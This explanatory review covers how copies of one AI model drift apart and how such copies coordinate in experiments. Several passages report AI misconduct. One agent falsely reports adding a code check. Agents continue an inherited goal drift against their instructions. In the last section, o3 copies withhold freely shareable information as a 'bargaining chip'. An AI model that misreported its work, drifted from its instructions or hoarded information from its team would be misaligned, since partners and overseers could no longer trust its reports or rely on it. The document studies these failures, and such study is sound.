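Suppose two copies of a model must choose between repairs X and Y, each is right 80% of the time, and both choose X. If their errors are independent, X is right with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the probability is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.12), or about 0.86. If the correlation is 0.9, the probability is about 0.81, barely higher than the 0.80 from the first copy's choice alone.

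These measurements come from models that all answered the same questions. Copies of one model that read different logs should share fewer errors, because some errors come from the logs rather than the model. Their agreement is then stronger evidence that they are right, if they reached their conclusions before learning each other's.

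## How fast instances of one model drift apart

Two copies of a model start with the same beliefs because they have the same weights. Random sampling and rounding errors can make them diverge within a single answer, even if their contexts are identical. Reading different material then changes their beliefs over the course of a task, and saved notes or further training can preserve those changes after it ends.

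### Random sampling and rounding errors

Suppose two copies with the same context have a 98% chance of randomly drawing the same token (a short piece of text) at each step. The chance that their first 100 tokens are identical is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. For the first 300 tokens, it is about 0.2%.

Developers control this randomness with a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so identical contexts should lead to identical answers, but in practice they often don't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the model Qwen3-235B, asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, after which 992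 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave "New York City".

The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010.

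A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order of the additions. An instance's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines Lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Such tiny errors matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. In one example, a model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different set-up, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so it chose "have" instead and the rest of the answer changed.

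When one reasoning model used a common 16-bit number format, more than 90% of its answers to a set of mathematics problems differed between set-ups. With a 32-bit format, only 2.2% differed, but this format takes about twice as much memory and time. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the reasoning models' answers to almost every problem diverged within about 100 tokens.

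Rounding errors changed the models' conclusions as well as their wording. One reasoning model answered the same 30 competition problems with the same weights in each of the 12 set-ups, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems.

Developers can remove this source of disagreement if they accept slower answers. Thinking Machines Lab's corrected software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version with an average slowdown of about 34%. This version can also make random draws repeatable by giving two instances the same starting number for their random number generators. But this keeps copies in agreement only while their contexts are identical, and such copies would duplicate each other's work.

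### When different wording leads to different actions

Many differences in wording are harmless. For example, Queens is part of New York City, so the two answers about Feynman express compatible beliefs. Wording matters when it changes a conclusion that an instance builds on, or what the instance reads next. If two copies type different words into a search engine, they may get different documents, and from then on they have different evidence.

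In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting. The tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any differences came from the models. Fewer than 5% of the final responses matched word for word, but the models were much more consistent in which tools they used.

To compare two sequences of tools, Yagubyan counted how many tools one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into the other. Their similarity is 1 minus the ratio of this count to the length of the longer sequence. For example, suppose one run finds an email, looks up the sender and schedules a meeting, while another skips the lookup. Adding the lookup to the second run makes the sequences match, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

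The average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the details the models entered into them. The models succeeded 90% of the time when the sequences were at least 0.90 similar, and 61% of the time when the sequences were less similar. Differences in the details, such as date formats or search terms, did not predict failure. Of the runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps.

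*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The table shows how many different sequences of actions each model produced, and how often it was right on questions where its runs were consistent (at most two sequences) and on questions where they were inconsistent (at least four).

| Model | Different sequences in ten runs | Accuracy when consistent | Accuracy when inconsistent |
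|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 86% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 87% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82% | 65% |

Hard questions explain part of the difference in accuracy, because they make a model both inconsistent and wrong. When Mehta accounted for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy weakened for three models and disappeared for Claude. Consistent runs can also be wrong. Claude's runs were consistent on 61% of the questions that most of them got wrong.

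Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. In a smaller test at temperature zero, Mehta ran each model five times on each of 20 questions. Claude and Gemini always repeated the same sequence, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences per question and Llama averaged 2.3. Copies of some models often take different actions after a step or two despite having identical contexts, but this is fairly rare for other models.

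### Different contexts

Copies that do separate work soon have much larger differences in their contexts. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested how this affects a model's beliefs in three stages:

1. They asked a fresh instance to choose between two opposing statements, or to choose an action that implied a view.
2. The instance then debated the topic with another model, listened to the other model's attempts to persuade it, read long documents, or did its own research.
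3. They asked the same question again, with all the new text still in the instance's context.

An instance's stated belief counts as shifted if it chooses a different statement, such as one supporting veganism, and its behaviour counts as shifted if it takes a different action, such as booking a table at a vegan restaurant. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, with stated belief first and behaviour second.

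| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok-4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
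| Gemini-2.5-Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

GPT-5 changed more than half of its stated beliefs after ten rounds of debate, but very few after research. However, the debates covered moral dilemmas and safety questions, which Geng and colleagues chose partly because models tend to disagree on them, while the reading and research covered political topics such as gun control. The debate figures therefore probably overstate how much GPT-5 would change its mind about an ordinary question.

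Research may also have had less effect because the research agents kept short excerpts and summaries in their contexts, whereas the reading task filled the context with up to 80,000 words of a single author's work.

Random sampling could explain some of the changes, since a fresh instance may answer the same question differently when asked twice. This effect must have been small for GPT-5's stated political beliefs, because only 1.7% of its answers changed after research. It could be larger for contested moral questions.

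All six models date from 2025, and they differ so much from each other that the figures are a poor guide to how far newer models would shift.

### How the shift depends on length

When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs shifted mostly in the first few rounds, while the shift in behaviour kept growing over ten rounds. A developer who asked two copies for their opinions could therefore find those opinions stable while the copies' behaviour was still changing.

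The effect of longer reading depended on the text. Geng and colleagues gave four models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens from two conservative and two progressive works. The shift in their answers generally kept growing as the models read more of the conservative works, but it appeared early or not at all with the progressive works. The models' initial answers were mostly progressive, which left more room to move in a conservative direction.

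These experiments compare a model with its earlier self, so they don't directly measure how far two copies would drift apart. As a rough estimate, if two copies start with the same answer and each changes it independently with probability s, they will disagree with probability 2s(1 − s). With GPT-5's figures, two copies would disagree on about 50% of questions after separate debates, 23% after separate reading and 3% after separate research. Persuasion shifted GPT-5's beliefs more than debate did, but two copies would disagree on only 40% of questions afterward because both would often switch to the same new answer.

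The independence assumption fails if the copies read texts that push them in opposite directions. Before reading, GPT-5 gave conservative answers to 21.6% of the political questions. This share rose by 7.2 percentage points after it read conservative works and fell by 1.4 points after it read progressive ones. The shares for two copies that had read opposite material would therefore differ by about 9 points.

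### Evidence or framing

New evidence should change an agent's mind, so a change of belief is not necessarily a mistake. Geng and colleagues tested whether specific information caused the shifts by deleting the sentences most relevant to each question from the reading material. In this test, Grok-4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative works, both with the full text and with the 200 most relevant sentences deleted. They concluded that the general framing of a text matters more than particular facts in it.

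This conclusion is doubtful, because Grok-4 also changed 90% of its answers when it read only those 200 sentences. Either part of the text alone produced the full effect, so the test can't show which part mattered when Grok-4 read both.

If two copies with the same goals disagree because they know different facts, they can tell each other those facts. But if the tone of a long document has changed one copy's beliefs, that copy may have no particular fact to pass on.

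### Whether drift keeps growing

It might seem that the longer an instance works, the further it will drift. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at a certain level. They measured how far a model's probabilities for the next token were from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, with the same conversation in its context. If the model gives token y a probability of q(y) and the reference model gives it p(y), the distance is

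D = Σ_y q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two models give every token the same probability. Their account of how it changes from turn t to turn t + 1 is, in its simplest form,

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + a + bDₜ + random noise

Here a pushes the model away from the reference, and b, which is negative, pulls it back more strongly as the distance D grows. The two effects balance when D equals −a/b. For example, if a is 2 and b is −0.5, they balance at a distance of 4, and without noise a model that starts at 0 moves to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75. A reminder that reduces the distance by 1 every turn would lower the balance point to 2.

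Dongre and colleagues tested drift in two tasks. In one, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal style while new instructions pushed it to be chattier. In the other, models played customers with fixed goals, such as exchanging a keyboard, in conversations with a customer service agent. The models' distance from GPT-4.1 fluctuated but did not keep growing over eight to ten turns. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average distance by 6% to 12% in the customer service task. A judge model's average rating of how well the models kept to their roles rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

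The results show that drift did not keep growing over these few turns, but they are weak evidence that anything pulled the models back. Suppose a model has no tendency to return, and its distance each turn is just a fixed average m plus fresh noise. Then

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = m − Dₜ + new noise

which has the same form as their equation, with b = −1. An unusually high value will tend to be followed by a lower one simply because it was unusual. The value of b that Dongre and colleagues found was −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B, so plain noise would explain these results equally well.

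Other estimates are doubtful. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.44, which would turn a deviation of 1 into −1.44 on the next turn and about 2.1 on the one after, with the swings continuing to grow. An eight-turn conversation has only seven turn-to-turn changes, so the estimates are probably very imprecise. Reminders lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6 for this model, but for Llama 3.1 70B it rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

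Two copies that each stay at a steady distance from a reference model can still be close together or far apart, just as two ships 100 kilometres from a harbour can be side by side or 200 kilometres apart. Ten turns is also short for an agent. When Mehta tested agents on real software problems, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 82 steps per task.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the most dramatic evidence of continued drift, but all 847 of its workflows were simulated. In these simulated groups of agents working together, a stability index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 per 50 after several hundred. The acceleration reflects how Rath designed the simulation, so it can't show whether real agents behave this way.

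Geng and colleagues provide better evidence that drift can continue, because they tested real models and found that some shifts kept growing up to 80,000 tokens. Whether drift levels off seems to depend on what the copies are doing and on what one measures. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents tend to lose track of their task in long contexts and react to small changes in wording, and that such weaknesses remain hard to characterise.

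### Saved notes

When every session starts with a fresh instance, any drift in one session disappears before the next. If an instance saves notes for its successor, some of the drift can carry over.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two copies keep separate notes, and each session adds 1 percentage point to the gap between their beliefs. The notes preserve a share r of the gap from one session to the next. After n sessions, the gap is

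1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹

The gap approaches 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1, but grows without limit if the notes preserve everything (r = 1). If each session is equally likely to push the beliefs 1 point in either direction, some of the changes cancel and the typical gap is smaller.

| Share of the gap that notes preserve | Gap after 20 sessions, same direction each time | Typical gap after 20 sessions, random direction |
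|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 4.5 |

Small drift in each session can add up to large drift over many sessions, especially if it keeps going in the same direction. A copy that always works on the same part of a project and reads the same kind of document will probably drift further than one whose tasks vary.

Notes can also increase a disagreement when neither copy has learned anything new. Suppose A has seen a log entry that gives repair X a probability of 0.8, and B has seen one that gives it 0.2. Each writes down its conclusion but not the evidence behind it. In the next session, each reads its own note and sees the same log entry again. If each treats the note and the entry as independent evidence, A's odds for X rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, and B's probability falls to 0.06. The gap has grown from 0.6 to 0.88 because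 each copy counted one log entry twice. The copies could avoid this by recording which log entry led to each conclusion.

### Separate training

If developers train copies further on different data, the weights themselves move apart. This happens in federated learning, a method for training one model on data that has to stay in different places, such as people's phones:

1. A server sends the same weights to every device.
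2. Each device trains its copy for a number of steps on its own data.
3. The server averages the copies' weights and sends the result back to every device.

All the copies have the same objective, a low error on all the data combined. But in the second step, each copy can only reduce the error on its own data.

Suppose two copies of a model, A and B, each have a single weight, w. A's error is w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0. B's error is 4(w − 10)²/2, which is lowest at w = 10 and rises four times as steeply on either side. The average of the two errors is lowest at w = 8. In each training step, a copy changes its weight by one tenth of the slope of its error, so A closes 10% of its distance to 0 and B closes 40% of its distance to 10.

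If the server averages the weights after every step, the model settles at 8, just as if one copy had trained on all the data. The table shows what happens if the copies take more steps between averages.

| Steps between averages | Gap between the copies before averaging | Where the averaged weight settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

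The gap between the copies grows quickly at first and then levels off, because each copy eventually reaches the best weight for its own data and stops there. Averaging brings the copies back together every time, but at the wrong weight. With 50 steps between averages, each copy's weight no longer depends on the shared starting point, so the server averages 0 and 10 and gets 5.

A plain average treats both copies' data as equally informative. In this example, B's data should get four times the weight because B's error rises four times as steeply. Weights of 1 and 4 give an average of (0 + 4 × 10)/5 = 8. The pooled posterior likewise depends on how much evidence each agent has, not only on the agents' opinions.

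A correction during training can also fix the average. At the start of each round, the server calculates the slope of the combined error and sends each copy the amount by which its own slope differs from the combined slope. Each copy then subtracts this difference from its slope at every step. Once the shared weight is 8, the combined slope is zero, so neither copy moves, however many steps it takes.

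Averaging can fail more badly in networks with many weights, because different sets of weights can produce the same output. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights and the right output is 1. One copy has learned the weights 1 and 1, and another has learned −1 and −1. Both copies output 1, but averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, so the averaged model outputs 0. Copies that start from the same weights and train only briefly are less likely to end up with such different weights. If both copies had started at 0.5 and 0.5, for example, ordinary training would have taken both to 1 and 1.

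### Drift in goals

So far the copies' goals have stayed the same. Giving an agent accurate information can show whether its beliefs or its goals have changed. In the price program, copy B writes new prices directly to the database because it doesn't know about A's cache. If someone tells B about the cache, it will choose another method. An agent that had come to care only about speed would keep writing directly to the database.

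Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether agents keep to their goals in a simulated stock market. The instructions told each agent to maximise profit, while messages from people such as worried scientists urged it to protect the environment. Agents had to choose between profitable stocks and green ones. The measure of drift was

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total budget

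If an agent invests 70 out of 100 in profitable stocks and 30 in green ones, the measure is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. When the agent has invested its whole budget, the measure equals the share it invested against its instructions.

An older model, GPT-4o-mini, gradually drifted from its goal under the pressure over 30 steps. The newer models barely drifted. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after 30 steps, with the record of its actions in their contexts, several continued its drift. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash generally moved even further from the goal. Among the models tested, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it within ten steps.

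A model's own records can also mislead it. In another test, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps before Menon and colleagues changed its instructions to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably.

Some of this behaviour may be a misunderstanding rather than a change in goals. Several agents stated the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the green ones they had inherited. When the instructions explicitly said that the budget included existing holdings, GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly, which it had not done before. It seems to have had the right goal but a wrong belief about what its instructions required. The clarification made little difference to most of the other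 models.

The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank patients by whether they had insurance, almost all the newer models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because ranking patients is simpler than managing investments.

These experiments are the closest evidence here on how saved records pass drift on to copies of one model. Two copies with identical weights and instructions may pursue different goals if one inherits the record of an agent that drifted. The risk seems much greater with an inherited record than with ordinary pressure, at least for the models tested.

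### What nobody has measured well

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, come closest to measuring the distance between two copies. They run the same agent twice from the same point and compare its actions at each step. The difference d is 0 if the two actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relationship is unclear. The overall measure is the expected value of

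d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If γ is 0.9, two runs that contradict each other only at the first step score 1. Two runs that agree for three steps and then contradict each other for ever score 0.9³/(1 − 0.9), or about 7.3, out of a maximum of 10.

A low score guarantees that the next actions will usually match. If the score is 0.1, the runs can choose non-equivalent actions at most 20% of the time, because each such pair adds at least 0.5. At least 80% of the agent's probability must then be on actions that are equivalent to each other.

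Abichandani and colleagues also trained models to lower this score. Training roughly halved a small Qwen model's measured inconsistency on one set of tasks, but made no difference on a set of longer customer service tasks. On one task, it made the model fail more often.

This measure covers actions and starts from identical contexts. Nobody seems to have measured well how far two copies' beliefs diverge after, say, an hour of separate work on the same project. The studies of drift compare a model with its earlier self, a reference model or its instructions. They also track drift by tokens, turns or steps, and an hour of work could contain very different numbers of these.

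Researchers could measure drift by giving several copies of a model different parts of one project and pausing them at regular intervals. At each pause, the researchers would duplicate every copy's context and ask the duplicates how likely various claims about the project were to be true. The original copies would then continue without seeing the questions, so the questions could not influence their later work.

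The researchers would also have to subtract the effect of random sampling. Suppose the average squared difference between answers is 0.01 for two duplicates of the same copy and 0.05 for duplicates of two different copies. The extra 0.04 comes from the copies' separate histories, and its square root, 0.2, is the typical gap in belief.

Some of that gap would be justified. If A has added a cache and B has no way of knowing, they should have very different beliefs about whether there is one. To estimate how much of the gap reflects different evidence, the researchers could give both copies the same accurate list of the facts either had found and measure how much the gap shrank.

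## Experiments on copies that share a goal but not information

Several researchers have given copies of one model the same goal but different information, then measured how well the copies work together. Some used games small enough to show exactly where coordination fails, and others used real programming work. When the copies fail to work together, the cause may be different beliefs, the lack of an agreed rule for what to do, or a model too weak for the task.

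### A signal with no agreed meaning

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a game called Cat and Dog. Two players, Alice and Bob, share a score. Alice sees an animal that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, has to name it. Alice can turn on a light that Bob can see, leave it off, remove the wall, or end the game.

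| Alice | Bob | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | – | 1 |
| Removes the wall | Names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Turns the light on or leaves it off | Guesses right | 10 |
| Turns the light on or leaves it off | Guesses wrong | −10 |
| Turns the light on or leaves it off | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

The players could score 10 every time if they had agreed in advance that the light means "cat". Agreeing that it means "dog" would work just as well, but they have agreed on neither. Let c be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. If he guesses, the expected score from signalling is 10c − 10(1 − c) = 20c − 10, which is more than the 5 from removing the wall only if c is above 0.75. With no convention, c is 0.5 and the expected score is 0, so Alice should remove the wall.

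Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning was inherently better, then settled on "cat" as the usual meaning of a light that is on. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "dog" was the natural meaning.

Hayler and colleagues then told each model that its partner was an identical instance of itself. GPT-5.2 did worse, even though this should help a model that has a consistent idea of the natural meaning, because both copies would have the same idea. As Alice, it removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It now turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, also removed the wall less often when they saw a dog, down from more than 95% of the time to about 50%.

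One possible explanation is that each copy finds it natural for the light to mean the animal it sees, whether a cat or a dog. The copies had no convention for what the light meant, but wrongly believed that their shared weights gave them one.

Gemini 3 Pro was the exception. It consistently used the light to mean "cat" in both roles, so its copies coordinated with each other, though not with other models. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, removed the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice, so it scored 5 with every partner, including itself.

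Results for other newer models are mixed. The table shows how often three of these models removed the wall with a small, medium or large allowance for reasoning.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall much less often than the older GPT-5.2. Leaving the wall in place would not be a mistake if Sol's copies agreed on what the light means, but the figures cover only Alice's choices, so they don't show whether the copies agreed. A lack of general ability doesn't seem to explain the unsafe choices, since the small Qwen3-14B usually made the safe choice and the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not.

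In another test, each model wrote a program that could play both roles. Hayler and colleagues then combined the Alice half of one program with the Bob half of another. Copies that write such programs are given exactly the same text, so their programs differ only because of random sampling or rounding errors.

| Model | Both halves from one program | Halves from two programs by the same model |
|---|---|---|
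| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 |

Each model wrote only six programs, so these averages are rough, but they show that identical weights and text don't guarantee a shared convention. Across the models, some programs treated "cat" and "on" as the first item in each pair and matched them. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which matched "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order isn't a safe guide either, because it depends on the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

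Copies can learn a convention if they play repeatedly and see the results. In a ten-round version of the game with a maximum score of 100, two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83 and two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96. Always playing safe would have earned 50.

Hayler and colleagues also gave every model a short written principle telling it to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace. In the one-round game, four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then removed the wall and scored 5 in every pairing, while GPT-5 mini averaged slightly less. The principle was less reliable when models wrote programs. Halves from two programs by the same model averaged 3.5 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 4.25 for DeepSeek V3.2. In the ten-round game, the averages for GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast fell to 50 because the copies kept playing safe instead of forming a convention.

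### Matching and differing

Copies that reason alike should easily make the same choice but struggle to make different ones. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* with 13 models in about 53,000 games. The copies chose at the same time and could not communicate, but each knew that the others ran on the same model. Each copy was instructed to maximise its own reward, so the most relevant games here are those in which both players gain by matching or both gain by differing.

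The scores compare each result with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. A score of 0 means the copies did as well as in the worst equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. A score of 1 is the best possible joint result, and −1 is the worst possible.

Suppose two copies each choose one of two jobs, and they earn 10 if they choose the same job and 0 otherwise. If they choose at random, they earn 5 on average, which is the equilibrium value. If their shared habits lead them to the same job 90% of the time, they earn 9 on average, for a score of (9 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.8. But if they earn 10 only by choosing different jobs, copies with the same habits earn 1 on average, for a score of (1 − 5)/(5 − 0) = −0.8.

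Several small models followed this pattern. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B scored above 0 when they had to match and below −0.5 when they had to differ. Size made little difference among the 11 smaller models, which had 1 to 14 billion weights.

The two most capable models did much better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 both when its copies had to match and when they had to differ. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best possible result in five of the seven types of game. In the example with two jobs, copies with identical text could not average above 0 when they had to differ, because both copies would choose a given job with the same probability and would therefore clash at least half the time. The successful copies probably used something that distinguished them, such as one being Player 1 and the other Player 2.

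This success may not extend to larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues also tested two teams of two or three copies each, but only with the smaller models, because of the cost. When the teams stood to benefit from making similar choices, the best score was 0.13 with two possible actions, and even the leading models scored below 0 with three possible actions.

### Random choices that are not independent

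Copies with nothing to tell them apart can still choose at random, which usually produces some variety, but only if their random choices are independent. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four copies to decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. Their shared goal was for a third of the group to take part. The group's loss was (f − 1/3)², where f was the share that took part.

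Most groups also saw an identifier, a long random number unrelated to the task. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash used it to decide whether to take part, although nobody had told them to. They tended to take part if the number was in the lowest third of its range.

| What happens | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly one copy takes part | 0.007 |
| Each copy has its own random identifier | 0.04 to 0.05 |
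| Each copy independently takes part with probability 1/3 | 0.056 |
| Nobody takes part | 0.111 |
| All four copies see the same identifier | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| The identifiers begin with the same time stamp | 0.37 to 0.39 |

When the copies shared an identifier, they applied the same rule to the same number, so about 90% of the groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% if the copies had chosen independently. A common type of identifier, which begins with its creation time, caused a different failure. When a system created four of these in the same millisecond, they began with the same digits and were all far below a third of the range, so more than 90% of the copies took part.

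Explicitly telling the copies to choose randomly and independently only partly solved the problem. When copies shared an identifier, 61% of GPT-6 Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous. When each copy instead received its own random number, labelled as a random seed, it took part if and only if that number was below 1/3, in all 768 cases.

Four copies numbered 1 to 4 would have done best if only copy 1 had taken part. But GPT-6 Sol's copies 1 to 4 took part 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of the time, respectively, so on average more than two did. They had no convention for using their numbers to decide who should take part. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash are recent models, so general progress in AI has not yet solved this problem.

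More capable models may do worse at sharing a limited resource. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Larger models exceeded its capacity in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Independent random choices with suitable odds would exceed it in about 26% to 31%. This is only weak evidence about copies with one goal, because each agent pursued its own reward and the comparison did not control for all other differences between the runs.

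### Pairs of coding agents

Programming has no short list of moves, so agents have to work out what their partner needs to know. Khatua and colleagues built 652 paired tasks from 12 open-source programs. Each agent in a pair added one feature. The two features were compatible but often required changes to the same code. A pair succeeded only if the combined code passed the tests for both features.

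Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. The single agent did better partly because it knew both requests.

In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. But if the agents succeeded or failed independently, a 69% success rate with two would imply about 57% with three and 47% with four.

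The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages to each other. These messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but did not significantly increase success. Agents often agreed on where each would edit but not on what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines of a file but never discussed which parameter values to use, so the program failed even though their edits merged cleanly.

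Early, specific plans helped prevent conflicting edits. Conflicts occurred in 29% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and in 51% of the other runs.

Wrong expectations about the partner were the most common cause of failure. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to this by teaching models to distrust claims they can't verify. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, so it could not see whether its partner had made a change. Such distrust is sometimes justified. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the combined code.

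Different beliefs therefore explain much of the gap between pairs and single agents, though weak ability also matters, since single agents failed about half the tasks. Newer models probably still have this gap. In the tests by Mediratta and colleagues, two Claude Opus 4.8 agents also did much worse than one, although those two could not exchange messages.

### Withholding information that costs nothing to share

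An agent can also withhold useful information. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of a model in a simulated organisation for 20 rounds and told them all to maximise the organisation's total revenue. The copies started with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each copy always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces. A public list showed who held each piece. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept it too, so the best policy was to ask for whatever one needed and send whatever others requested.

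A program that followed this policy completed about 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time, so that a copy only had to answer requests and submit its finished tasks, or only had to make requests and submit. The table gives completed tasks as a share of the program's total.

| Model | Normal | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
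| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1-mini did badly in every condition, which suggests it wasn't very capable at the tasks. OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when it didn't have to answer requests, so it understood the tasks. But it completed few of them when its copies could choose whether to share information, even though it is more capable than o3-mini.

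The copies' private reasoning supports the view that o3 withheld information deliberately. Yadav and colleagues found talk of withholding or bargaining in 39% of o3's recorded thoughts and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 copy called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered 95% of requests under normal conditions but completed far fewer tasks when the requests became automatic. If it were simply unwilling to share, it should have answered fewer requests under normal conditions. Perhaps the large number of automatic requests overwhelmed it.

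Copies with the same weights and instructions may therefore not act on the same goal. Each o3 copy received credit for its own tasks and could see the others' revenue, and it may have tried to maximise its own revenue. When Yadav and colleagues paid senders a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece of information they shared, o3 completed almost three times as many tasks.

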